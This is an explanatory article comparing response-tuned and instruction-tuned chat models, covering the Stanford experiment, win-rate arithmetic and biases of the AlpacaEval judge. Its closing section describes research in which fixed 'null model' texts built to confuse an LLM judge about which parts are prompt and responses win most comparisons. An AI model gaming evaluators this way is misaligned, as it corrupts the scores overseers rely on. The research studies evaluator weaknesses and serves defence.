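# Measuring whether chat models trained without instructions are as helpful as instruction-tuned ones

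## Tuning with and without instructions, and what "equally helpful" can mean

A chat model is a language model that answers requests. Developers usually make one in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model. In the second, instruction tuning, they train the base model further on examples of an assistant doing what a user asked. In 2024, two research groups, one at Stanford and one in South Korea, left the users' requests out of the second stage and found that the resulting models still answered requests. Other researchers skip the second stage and only place a few example answers in the base model's prompt. How helpful such models are compared with ordinary chat models depends a good deal on how one defines and measures "as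 helpful".

A base model tends to continue a request instead of answering it. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, reported an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might well write more requests of the same kind, about climate change or the big bang. Leike explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 guesses at a pattern, as if the words were on a random webpage. Such a line could easily be one item in a list on a webpage, so it is reasonable for the model to predict another item, even though that is useless as an answer.

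OpenAI made InstructGPT by tuning GPT-3 on demonstrations written by people and on people's rankings of the model's outputs. According to *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI also suggested that the tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. Tuning a model without instructions is a much harder test of that suggestion.

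### The two training objectives

Instruction tuning starts from a set of k pairs, each an instruction and a good response to it. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, the Stanford study, write the objective as follows:

minimise −(1/k) Σ log p(responseᵢ | instructionᵢ)

Here p(response | instruction) is the probability that the model gives to the whole response, token by token, when the instruction stands before it. Making the sum smaller means making the good responses more probable after their own instructions. Response tuning changes one term:

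minimise −(1/k) Σ log p(responseᵢ | empty string)

Training without instructions uses the same responses and the same sum, but leaves out the instruction. This can teach a model what responses look like in general, but it gives no direct information about which response belongs to which instruction.

In practice, a template places a marker before the instruction to open the user's turn and another before the response to open the assistant's turn. Suppose the training data contain a request for a tiramisu recipe, and a user later asks for a pancake recipe.

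| Model | Text in training | Text in use | Likely continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Ordinary documents | "Give me a recipe for pancakes" | Another request, such as one for a cake recipe |
| Instruction-tuned | User marker, request for tiramisu, assistant marker, tiramisu recipe | User marker, request for pancakes, assistant marker | A pancake recipe |
| Response-tuned | User marker, nothing, assistant marker, tiramisu recipe | User marker, request for pancakes, assistant marker | The open question: pancakes, tiramisu or nonsense |

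In use, both tuned models receive exactly the same text, although the response-tuned model's tuning never included a request before a response. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) also dropped the user marker from training. Neither version of response tuning removes every trace of the instructions. For example, a response that opens by offering to help plan a three-day trip to Paris reveals most of the request that prompted it.

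Both groups took their responses from existing instruction-tuning datasets:

- LIMA has about 1,000 pairs, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, selected mostly from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and in part wrote themselves.
- Alpaca has 52,000 pairs, which Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, generated with OpenAI's model text-davinci-003; An and colleagues used a cleaned version with responses from GPT-4.
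- Dolly has about 15,000 pairs, which employees of the software company Databricks wrote, as Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) recounts.

### Why near-parity would matter

On the usual account, a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and its ability to follow instructions from later training. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) still makes this division. Zhou and colleagues had already questioned it with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which says that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with users. They supported this by showing that 1,000 well-chosen instruction-response pairs sufficed for a strong chat model. Researchers still disagree about how much data instruction tuning needs, as *Optimising Language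 Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes. But even 1,000 pairs give the model 1,000 examples of a response that fits its instruction, and it might learn the general link from them. Response tuning removes these examples. If the model still answers the question it is given, it must have learned the link elsewhere, probably in pretraining.

On a companion page, Stanford NLP's *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt recalls having expected response tuning to produce "a nonsense model".

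A base model can have learned which responses go with which instructions and still fail to answer. In an invented example, a base model that sees a request for pancakes gives a pancake recipe a probability of one in a million, a tiramisu recipe one in a billion, and a further request one in a hundred. It ranks the two recipes correctly, but it will almost always write the further request. If tuning then makes everything that looks like a recipe 100,000 times more probable, the pancake recipe rises to one in ten and the tiramisu recipe only to one in ten thousand. The pancake recipe is now the most likely of the three, even though tuning didn't teach the model which recipe matches the request. Hewitt and colleagues propose a mechanism of this kind, and they found that base models rank an instruction's own response above a response to some other instruction about as often as instruction-tuned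 models do.

An ability "learned in pretraining" may still come from instruction data, because some developers now mix such data into the pretraining text. A base model made that way has in effect already had instruction tuning. Hewitt and colleagues therefore included OLMo-7B-Feb2024, an open model whose makers had not intentionally put any instruction data into its pretraining. Even so, ordinary web text contains many questions followed by answers. An and colleagues mention Stack Exchange threads as a place where a model could learn the pattern.

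### Three things "comparable" can mean

The weakest claim of equal helpfulness is that both models usually give usable answers. A stronger claim is that judges who compare the two models' answers have no preference overall. A third is that the models do what the user asked equally often, such as writing a recipe that serves four or contains no alcohol.

In practice, one of these claims can hold for a model when another does not, including for models that had ordinary instruction tuning. When Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of LIMA's responses by hand, they found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt and judged half of the 50 excellent. Yet human judges in the same study preferred GPT-4's response to LIMA's on 57% of prompts. Alpaca nearly tied with text-davinci-003 when five of its student authors compared the two blind, winning 90 comparisons to 89. But Taori and colleagues also remarked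 that Alpaca seemed more prone to making things up than text-davinci-003, and gave the example of a wrong capital for Tanzania. That was an impression and not a count, but it shows how judges can prefer two models equally often even when one is right more often.

A weaker result than any of these is that two tuned models are closer to each other than either is to the base model. This is very easy to show. An and colleagues' raters judged 94% to 99% of the responses from four untuned models not acceptable, so almost any model that stays on the subject and stops at a sensible point will look like a chat model by comparison.

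### Baselines and instruments

What "equally helpful" means also depends on the comparison model. A matched baseline is an instruction-tuned model built from the same base model and responses as the model under test, but trained with the instructions included. The instructions are then almost the only difference between the two models, so a gap between them is a fair estimate of what the instructions contributed. Both response-tuning studies used matched baselines.

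A released baseline is the developer's own published chat version of the base model, as InstructGPT is for GPT-3. Released chat models have usually had much more than instruction tuning. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes off-the-shelf models as commonly tuned to follow instructions, to fit human preferences and to reason. If a response-tuned model did worse than a released baseline, the cause might be the missing instructions, the smaller dataset or the lack of preference training. Zhou and colleagues made a related point about the commercial products they compared with LIMA, some of which may have been trained on millions of real user prompts.

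A matched baseline has the opposite weakness. Two models tuned on the same thousand responses can be equally helpful but both fairly poor, and comparing them with each other will not reveal that they are poor. Parity with a matched baseline is evidence about where the ability comes from. Testing whether a response-tuned model could replace the chat model people actually use would require a comparison with the released baseline.

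Researchers have four main kinds of instrument, and each suits a different claim.

Pairwise preference measures whether judges prefer one model to another. A judge sees one prompt and two responses and picks the better one or, in many studies, declares a tie. The judge may be a paid rater, a member of the public or another language model, called an automatic judge.

Rating responses one at a time can help show whether answers are usable. An and colleagues had raters label each response excellent, sufficient or not acceptable. Their guidelines allowed a "sufficient" response to miss some minor requirements of the request, so two models can have the same share of acceptable answers even if one overlooks details far more often.

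Researchers use checklists to measure those details. They break each request into separate requirements and calculate the share that the response satisfies, called the requirement-following ratio. A request for a pancake recipe for two people, without eggs, in at most five steps has four requirements, counting the recipe itself. A recipe that includes an egg but meets the other requirements satisfies three. This partial credit inflates the scores of bad answers. The four untuned models whose responses An and colleagues' raters rejected almost entirely still satisfied between 21% and 36% of the requirements on a different set of prompts.

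Capability tests use questions with fixed right answers in knowledge, reasoning or mathematics. They can show whether tuning damaged what a model knew, but they are a poor guide to helpfulness. In An and colleagues' study, every base model had a higher average score on these tests than any of its tuned versions.

### The win rate

Most of the headline figures in this field are win rates. A win rate is the share of prompts on which judges prefer one model's response to the other's, with each tie counting as half:

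win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of prompts

Suppose a response-tuned model and its matched baseline answer 100 prompts, and the response-tuned model wins 30, ties 30 and loses 40. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate is (30 + 15) / 100, or 45%. A rate of 50% would mean no overall preference. Whether 45% is close enough to call the models equal depends on a margin that the researchers should set before they see the results.

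Other ways of counting the same votes give quite different numbers. Without the ties, the model won 30 of 70, or 43%. With ties counted as successes, it was "at least as good" on 60% of prompts, although it lost more often than it won. Zhou and colleagues reported LIMA's results this way. LIMA's response was better than or equal to GPT-4's on 43% of prompts, so its win rate (counting each tie as half a win) was lower unless there were no ties. Against Google's Bard the share was 58%, so its win rate was above 50% only if ties made up fewer than 16 of those 58 points. Hewitt and colleagues' main result is also about 43%, but it is a length-corrected win rate against a matched baseline rather than GPT-4.

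A 50% win rate can also come from either fifty wins and fifty losses or a hundred ties, and in the first case the two models may be good at different things. Ties are weak evidence that two models are equal. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), a study of public votes on chat models, found that draws were 35% to 37% more likely on the easiest and the least subjective queries, while the closeness of the two models' ratings made no substantial difference. Easy prompts therefore pull a win rate toward 50%. In the example above, adding 100 very easy prompts that all end in ties would, with no improvement in the response-tuned model, raise its win rate from 45% to 47.5%.

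Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, define the win rate as the average probability that a judge prefers the model's response, taken over the prompts, the model's responses and the opponent's responses. The win rate can therefore change with the prompts, the opponent or the judge, as it did for Alpaca. Alpaca won 90 comparisons against text-davinci-003 and lost 89, a win rate of 50.3%. The 7-billion-parameter Alpaca had a win rate of only 26.5% on the leaderboard of AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic test that at the time used text-davinci-003 as its reference model and GPT-4 as its judge. Both the prompts and the judge differed between the two tests, and we can't tell from these figures alone which difference lowered the win rate more.

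## The Stanford experiment, in which response-tuned models won 43% of comparisons

Hewitt and colleagues compared every model they made from a given base model with the same opponent, an ordinary instruction-tuned version of that base model, using the same prompts and judge. The response-tuned models won about 43% of these comparisons, while the base models won less than 5%.

### How the experiment worked

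Hewitt and colleagues used two base models of about 7 billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B and the somewhat weaker OLMo-7B-Feb2024. They tuned one copy of each on LIMA's 1,030 instruction-response pairs as the matched baseline, and response-tuned another copy of each on the responses alone.

With so few training examples, the number of passes over the data (epochs) can matter a good deal. They tried 5, 7, 10, 15 and 20 epochs for each method and kept the number with the highest win rate against OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on a separate validation set. They wrote the set's 56 instructions partly by hand and partly with GPT-4, including a question about what Samyang Buldak ramen is and a request for a Python function that sorts a list by each number's distance from 10. Choosing the epochs separately is fair to both methods, but with only 56 prompts, a single changed verdict moves the win rate by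 almost two points, so the choice could easily have missed the best setting for either method.

They then trained each model five times and ran the final comparison on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. A judge based on GPT-4 compared the two responses to each prompt, and they used a statistical correction to estimate what the result would be if the responses were equally long.

All the models used greedy decoding, producing the single most probable token at every step. This makes the test strict in one respect, because a model gets no credit for a pancake recipe that is only its second most likely continuation. But the test doesn't measure how often a model would respond badly if it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, as many chat products do.

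### A shortfall of about seven points

The response-tuned Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 43.3% against its matched instruction-tuned baseline, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points across five training runs. The base model's win rate was 2.4%. The response-tuned OLMo-7B-Feb2024 had a win rate of 43.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, compared with 4.7% for its base model. The gap to 50% is about six standard deviations for Llama and almost four for OLMo, so variation between training runs doesn't explain it. These standard deviations don't measure how much the win rates might change with different prompts.

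Hewitt and colleagues wrote that instruction tuning was consistently better than response tuning, "but not massively". Each response-tuned model was compared with an instruction-tuned model built from the same base model, so the nearly identical figures for Llama and OLMo don't mean that the two response-tuned models were equally helpful.

Models that behave very differently could have the same win rate of 43.3%. A response-tuned model could reach that rate by failing completely on 13.4% of prompts and splitting the other 86.6% evenly with its opponent. Its users would get a useless answer about once in every seven or eight requests. A model that gave slightly worse answers to every kind of prompt could also win 43.3% of comparisons, but it would be a reasonable substitute for its opponent.

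### Other models on the same scale

It is hard to judge a model from its win rate alone, but we can compare it with the other models that Hewitt and colleagues tested against the same instruction-tuned opponents. They trained most of these models on a single narrow task each. Unlike response tuning, this training includes instructions, but only of one type, such as "Write a poem called" followed by a title.

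| Adaptation of the base model | Win rate, Llama-2-7B (standard deviation) | Win rate, OLMo-7B-Feb2024 (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 2.4% (0.14) | 4.7% (0.57) |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% (0.36) | 6.3% (1.1) |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% (0.81) | 21.5% (0.86) |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% (0.70) | 10.4% (1.0) |
| 571 poems | 22.9% (0.97) | 21.9% (0.48) |
| 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems | 23.7% (0.74) | 30.3% (0.6) |
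| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% (0.40) | not tested |
| Response tuning on LIMA | 43.3% (1.1) | 43.7% (1.7) |

(The paper's introduction credits the 23.7% to poetry, which conflicts with its own table of results.)

The model tuned only on poems mostly answered in prose. When asked how the US states got their names, for example, it wrote about geographical features and early settlers. The mathematics-tuned model also gave ordinary answers to most requests, though it tended to end them with four hash signs and a number, as the solutions in its training data do. It used the full style of those solutions only when the request resembled a mathematics problem.

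The chess-tuned model is the exception. It responded to almost every request with a chess game, and its win rate was about that of the base model. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways that the opening moves are very easy to predict. As a control, the chess result shows that training in the chat template, with its markers and a definite end to each response, is not enough by itself to make a model answer requests.

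In their experience, models that produce text like a base model's have win rates in the low single digits, and models with reasonable responses score higher, for example above 10%. This is a low bar, because a response can seem reasonable and still be wrong. One of their single-task models explained that Georgia was named after "the King of Georgia" and Kentucky after a Colonel James Kent. Any judge would prefer this answer to an unrelated one, such as a chess game, because it is on topic and in the right form, but both claims are false.

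Odds show the differences more clearly than percentages do. The response-tuned Llama lost about 1.3 comparisons for each one it won, the mathematics-tuned model about 3.2, and the base model about 41. By this measure, response tuning came much closer to instruction tuning than mathematics tuning did, and most of the distance from the base model to a chat model lies between the base model's 2% win rate and the mathematics-tuned model's 24%.

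### Three rules and a 24% win rate

The rule-based model is the most surprising entry in the table, since it involved no training. Hewitt and colleagues wanted to know how simple the change from a base model to a chat model could be. They cite Lin and colleagues (2024), who found that a base model would have chosen 77.7% of the tokens in a good response anyway. But a small change isn't necessarily simple. A weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, and it could still be very hard to work out which moves to change.

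So they wrote a set of rules by hand, in about 20 lines of Python, and combined it with Llama-2-7B. At each step the rules give every token a score, and the combined model multiplies the base model's probability for that token by e raised to the score:

p(token) = p_base(token) × e^score / Z

Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to one. There are three rules:

- **Stop eventually.** The score of the token that ends the response rises steadily from 0 to 15 over the first 250 tokens. Halfway through, ending the response is already about 1,800 times more likely relative to other tokens than it would otherwise be.
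- **Change 15 tokens everywhere.** The opening bracket of the template's markers gets −4, which divides its relative probability by about 55. "I" gets −5 and "should" −6, because the base model often used such words to refuse or hedge. Line breaks, exclamation marks and some formatting symbols get +1.
- **Don't repeat.** Every token already in the response gets −1.5. On the companion page, Hewitt and colleagues explain that base models often wrote a reasonable first sentence and then kept producing variations on it.

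None of the three rules helps the model match an answer to a request, but the combination had a win rate of 24.4%. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the rule for stopping, 14.3% without the rule against repetition, and 16.3% without the 15 token changes.

This is good evidence that Llama-2-7B could already produce relevant answers, and that a few simple tendencies kept it from doing so. It doesn't show that a model with a 24% win rate is useful. The paper prints three of the model's answers, and only its explanation of kickball was good. When asked how the states got their names, the model described the country's size, population and early European settlers, and the printed part doesn't explain the names. When asked for actors who started their careers on Broadway, it listed shows and films with their dates. Hewitt and colleagues give the same assessment, but add that they did not pick the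 examples and that many other responses were more reasonable.

If the model's answers are often this weak, it can win a quarter of its comparisons only if the instruction-tuned opponent also gives weak answers fairly often, or if the judge rewards something other than a good answer. Either possibility also affects how to read the 43%. The main result shows that a response-tuned model comes fairly close to a modest chat model, since the researchers used GPT-3.5-turbo as the opponent only when choosing the number of epochs.

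### Could the instructions have leaked in?

Hewitt and colleagues checked two ways in which some of the link between instructions and responses might have survived response tuning.

The template's markers contain the words "user" and "assistant". A base model may have learned from web text that an assistant answers a user, so these words might explain part of the win rate. The researchers replaced them with the letters A and B and repeated the whole Llama experiment, including the choice of epochs. The win rate was 41.8%, compared with 43.3% with the original markers. The words may help a little, but they cannot explain the rise from 2.4%.

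Some responses also begin by restating the question. One LIMA response about learning languages, for example, opens by announcing a few reasons why immersion helps. A model trained on such responses could learn to restate a user's request and then continue from its own restatement. GPT-4 found such openings in 99 of the 1,030 responses and rewrote them without the restatement. OLMo models trained on the edited data had a win rate of 43.3%, compared with 43.7% before the edits.

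This second control is weaker than the matching averages suggest. The standard deviation across the five runs was 5.3 points, about three times as large as in the original experiment. Hewitt and colleagues call the increase curious but don't explain it. With that much variation, five runs could miss a real change of about five points in either direction. The editing also removed only the opening restatement. The rewritten response on language learning still mentions being "immersed in a language", so its subject is still clear. The control does make it unlikely that restated questions are the main reason response tuning works, but they could contribute.

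A larger leak could come from instruction data in the pretraining text. Hewitt and colleagues couldn't rule this out for Llama-2-7B, so they also tested OLMo-7B-Feb2024, whose pretraining text had no instruction data deliberately added. OLMo's win rate was about the same as Llama's, so deliberately added instruction data probably doesn't explain the result.

This will be harder to rule out for anyone who repeats the experiment on a recent model. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a way to turn ordinary pretraining documents into billions of instruction-answer pairs, using about 18 million templates based on real users' requests. A model can be pretrained entirely on these pairs. In controlled comparisons with the same number of training tokens, this gave better free-form answers than standard pretraining, so developers have a reason to do it. If such a model did well after response tuning,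 nobody could conclude that it had learned to answer requests from ordinary text.

### The response-ranking test

In the invented pancake example, the base model ranked the two recipes correctly before any tuning. To test whether real base models do this, Hewitt and colleagues took two instruction-response pairs at random from the Alpaca data and checked whether

p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction)

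where response′ belongs to the other pair. A model with no idea which response belonged to which instruction would pass about half the time.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| OLMo-7B-Feb2024 | 74.5% | 74.3% |

Instruction tuning did not improve the ranking, and for Llama the figure fell slightly. This supports the idea that the models learned during pretraining which responses suit which instructions.

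The base Llama-2-7B ranked responses slightly better than its instruction-tuned version but won only 2.4% of comparisons against it, so similar ranking ability is not evidence that two models are equally helpful. The ranking test only compares the probabilities a model assigns to two texts supplied by the researchers, so it doesn't measure how helpful the model's own responses are.

A random response is usually about a different subject, so a model can pass the test by recognising the subject, without detecting that a recipe serves two people when the user asked for four. But the test is harder when the right response is longer, because the formula compares the probabilities of whole responses, and longer texts are generally less probable. Suppose the right response has 100 tokens with a typical probability of 1/4 each, and the wrong one has 50 tokens with a typical probability of 1/8. The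 right response fits better token by token, but its total probability is 2⁻²⁰⁰ against 2⁻¹⁵⁰, so the model fails. Length, rather than confusion about the instruction, may therefore account for part of the 20% to 26% failure rate.

If this ranking explains why response tuning works, response-tuned models should do worse on the instructions where the base model ranks the responses wrongly. Checking this would be a more direct test, but Hewitt and colleagues do not report doing so.

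### Later work

The closest thing to a replication is the South Korean study by An and colleagues, published in the Findings of EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference, in November 2025. They used different base models and added human raters, so the basic finding does not depend on Llama-2, OLMo or a single automatic judge.

In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) ran nearly the reverse of this experiment. In ordinary instruction tuning, the model reads the instruction but trains only on predicting the response. They gave the two parts separate training weights between 0 and 1 and trained 525 models with different combinations. Some of these models trained only on predicting instructions. Many of them, though not all, still followed instructions better than the base model. This fits the Stanford group's view that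 quite a few kinds of training can accidentally trigger instruction following.

Chatterjee and colleagues also tried five base models with three datasets, and the ordinary weighting did not give the best average over five benchmarks in any of the 15 combinations. On LIMA, the best weighting raised that average by between 0.45% and 11% in relative terms. The matched instruction-tuned baseline might therefore have beaten the response-tuned models by more if it had been trained with the best weighting. I would not make too much of this, though, because they picked the best of 35 weightings after seeing the benchmark scores, which exaggerates the gain. Also, in 32 of the 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, the best weight for the instruction was zero, as in ordinary tuning.

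The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) takes the standard view that models generalise far more reliably after training on instruction-response pairs. The Stanford results do not contradict this, because a model can answer most requests without such training and still be less reliable. An average win rate would not show where it fails.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much information a pretrained model needs to perform well. They looked for the shortest program that brought a model to a given score, counting any examples or new weights towards the program's length. They cite the Stanford study among the evidence that a model can sometimes adapt with no change to its weights. In their own experiments, the shortest programs only added a prompt and brought modest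 gains.

On IFEval, a benchmark where a computer can check whether the model followed each instruction, the best result for the pretrained Olmo3-7B was 68.5%, which took a program of about 3 megabytes. Programs of about 12 kilobytes scored far below the maximum. A version of the network with no pretraining reached 26.6%, so that is the baseline rather than zero. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best score from the pretrained version was 49.6%, while the developer's finished model, whose later training included data for this benchmark, scored 70.5%.

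Vergara-Browne and colleagues count this as support for the view that tuning adds little, because three megabytes is tiny beside the terabytes of text used in pretraining. But it is far more than 20 lines of Python. Their method can only find upper limits, so shorter programs may exist. They also did not test response tuning or the three rules. Still, their results suggest that a base model needs much less to give a recognisable answer than to follow precise instructions as well as it can.

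## The AlpacaEval judge and its biases

The Stanford result of 43% came from AlpacaEval, so it depends on which answers AlpacaEval's judge favors. If the judge favors long answers or bulleted lists, the result could overstate or understate how close a response-tuned model is to its instruction-tuned baseline. Researchers have measured several such biases, and some matter much less when both models learned from the same responses.

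### From 805 prompts to one percentage

According to *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), 252 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts come from the Self-Instruct test set, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. Most are short, and EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, lists their average length as 165 characters.

The model under test and a reference model both answer every prompt. The public leaderboard has used GPT-4 Turbo as the reference since January 2024, but Hewitt and colleagues used their matched baseline. For each prompt, the software puts the two responses in random order, labels them "m" and "M", and asks a judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, to name the better one.

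The judge replies with a single token, and AlpacaEval records the probability the judge gave to each label, not just the label it chose. If the judge gives 70% to one response and 30% to the other, the first model gets 0.7 of a win and the second gets 0.3. A model's win rate is its average score over the 805 prompts. A score near 0.5 has the same effect as a tie, so the judge never has to declare one.

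Each score lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can't be more than 0.5. The standard error of an average over 805 prompts is therefore at most 0.5/√805, or about 1.8 points. The Stanford shortfall of almost seven points is nearly four times as large, so a different sample of similar prompts probably wouldn't have removed it, although the length correction adds some uncertainty. A smaller difference would be much harder to detect. If the true win rate were 48%, it would take about 2,500 prompts for the shortfall to reach two standard errors.

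The method is popular because it is cheap. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, a full run costs less than $10 and takes less than three minutes, while crowd workers cost about $300 and took about ten hours for every 1,000 comparisons. The documentation recommends the test for simple tasks during development and advises against using it to decide whether to release a model.

### Removing the effect of length

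Early versions of AlpacaEval heavily rewarded long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, which raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%. Asking it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' responses were equally long. They first fit a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's preference on each prompt from three terms:

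p(win) = logistic(a + b × tanh(ΔL / s) + c × d)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols are:

- a is the general difference between the two models.
- ΔL is the length of the tested model's response minus the length of the reference model's response, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh flattens out, so the first extra paragraph counts for more than the fifth. The number b measures how strongly length affects this judge's verdicts on this pair of models.
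- d is the difficulty of the prompt, and c measures how differently it affects the two models.

Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulties once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fitted a, b and c for each model separately. The second step is to set ΔL to zero, which removes the length term:

length-controlled win rate = average over prompts of logistic(a + c × d)

Suppose a model with a = −0.2 and b = 0.6 answers two prompts. Its response is one standard deviation longer than the reference response on the first prompt and two standard deviations longer on the second.

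| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model term, a | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Length term, b × tanh(ΔL / s) | +0.46 | +0.58 |
| Difficulty term, c × d | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| Win probability with all three terms | 61% | 49% |
| Win probability without the length term | 50% | 35% |

The average is 55% with the length term and 43% without it. The model wins more often than it loses, but according to the regression, this is because its answers are longer.

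The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and if one model gets 43% against another, the other gets 57%. The correction raised the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote fairly short answers, from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places on the leaderboard. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for detailed or brief answers moved its score between 22.9% and 64.3% before the correction, but only between 41.9% and 51.6% after it.

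The method treats length as separate from quality, which is questionable for response tuning. Response tuning trains a model on answers of all lengths without the requests that prompted them, so the model isn't shown which requests get a one-line answer and which get a page, as an instruction-tuned model is. If it leaves out half the steps of a recipe, the omission makes its answer both shorter and worse, but the regression may attribute some of the resulting loss to length. The corrected score would then understate how much the missing instructions reduce helpfulness.

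Dubois and colleagues knew that very short answers could distort the length-controlled win rate. They cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except where GPT-4 had done much better than the reference model at about the same length. The resulting set had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled one of 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. Adding a penalty that keeps b small reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

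A smaller problem is that the leaderboard's difficulty estimates come from comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, so they may be less accurate for correcting a comparison between a matched pair of 7-billion-parameter models.

### What a correlation of 0.98 shows

The usual argument for trusting AlpacaEval is that it ranks models much as people do. Dubois and colleagues compared its ranking of 38 models with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similar two rankings are, was 0.98 with length control and 0.94 without it. (The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so it could be partly luck.)

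This is good evidence that AlpacaEval can tell strong chat models from weak ones. But the models on its leaderboard were very unequal, with length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo from about 2% to 50%. The formula for the correlation shows how little the order of similar models matters:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ(difference in rank)² / (n × (n² − 1))

With 38 models, the denominator is 54,834. If a judge swapped the best model with the second-best, the third with the fourth, and so on down the ranking, each model would be one place away from its proper rank, and the correlation would be 1 − 228/54,834, or 0.996. A judge could therefore get all 19 of these close pairs wrong and still have a correlation above 0.98.

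A response-tuned model and its matched baseline are a close pair of this kind. The correlation also depends only on the models' order, so we can't use it to determine whether people would prefer the response-tuned model 43%, 35% or 48% of the time.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, observed the same problem in practice. They had five models answer the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, and then had each model score all the answers from 1 to 10. The top two models were nearly tied, averaging 8.75 and 8.72 across the five judges. The researchers then repeatedly drew smaller samples of the scores, rotating the judges from answer to answer. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full panel's ranking, but 20% of them put a different model first. When one randomly chosen judge scored every answer, 51% of the rankings did.

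### How often judges and people agree

Agreement with humans on single comparisons tests the judge more directly than agreement on rankings. For AlpacaEval, four crowd workers judged each of about 650 comparisons. A single worker matched the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time, and AlpacaEval's original GPT-4 judge matched the human majority 69.2%.

The judge did slightly better than a typical worker partly because it was more consistent. A rule that always picks the longer answer reached 62.2% agreement, only seven points below the judge, so some of the judge's agreement with workers may just reflect a shared preference for longer answers. According to the documentation, both the workers and the judges also tended to value style over factual accuracy.

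More recent judges still disagree with people fairly often. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) compared six judges with five human annotators on 120 pairs of answers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges scored between 0.21 and 0.32, and each annotator scored between 0.30 and 0.41 against the other four. Much of the disagreement was about ties. When a judge and an annotator both chose a winner, they agreed 69% to 75% of the time. The best judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, which is about as much as anyone could expect on these pairs.

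Random errors by the judge make two models look more equal than they are. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 30% of prompts, and the response-tuned model deserves to win 40% of the time. It keeps 70% of its deserved wins and gets 30% of its opponent's, so its measured win rate is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60%, or 46%. At the same error rate, a measured win rate of 43.3% would correspond to a true rate of about 33%. Nobody knows the error rate in the Stanford experiment, but random errors could only have made the shortfall look smaller. Such errors are therefore a bigger problem for a claim that two models are equal than for a claim that they differ.

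Judges are also least consistent when the two responses are similar in quality, as Casu and colleagues found by asking each judge the same question twice. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 116 of 438 repeated comparisons.

### High scores without better answers

Response length still affects AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama-3-8B to obey word limits, then tested it on AlpacaEval's prompts with stricter or looser limits. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo varied between 23% and 29%. This six-point range is almost as large as the gap between response tuning and instruction tuning.

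Some of the movement could come from real differences in quality, since a very short answer may leave out something useful. But the researchers argue that the right length is often undefined. Someone who asks for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff may want two sentences or several pages, and the prompt doesn't specify which.

The judge can even prefer answers that ignore the prompt. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models", which return the same text for every prompt. Texts that praised themselves or asked for a high score had win rates below 1%. But a text designed to confuse the judge about which parts of its input were the prompt and responses reached a length-controlled win rate of 76.8% against GPT-4 Turbo. An improved version, which they developed without using AlpacaEval's own prompts, reached 86.5%, compared with 57.5%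 for the best verified real model at the time.

Length control made the cheating more effective. The first successful text had a raw win rate of only 59.5%, lower than its length-controlled win rate, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the text being short.

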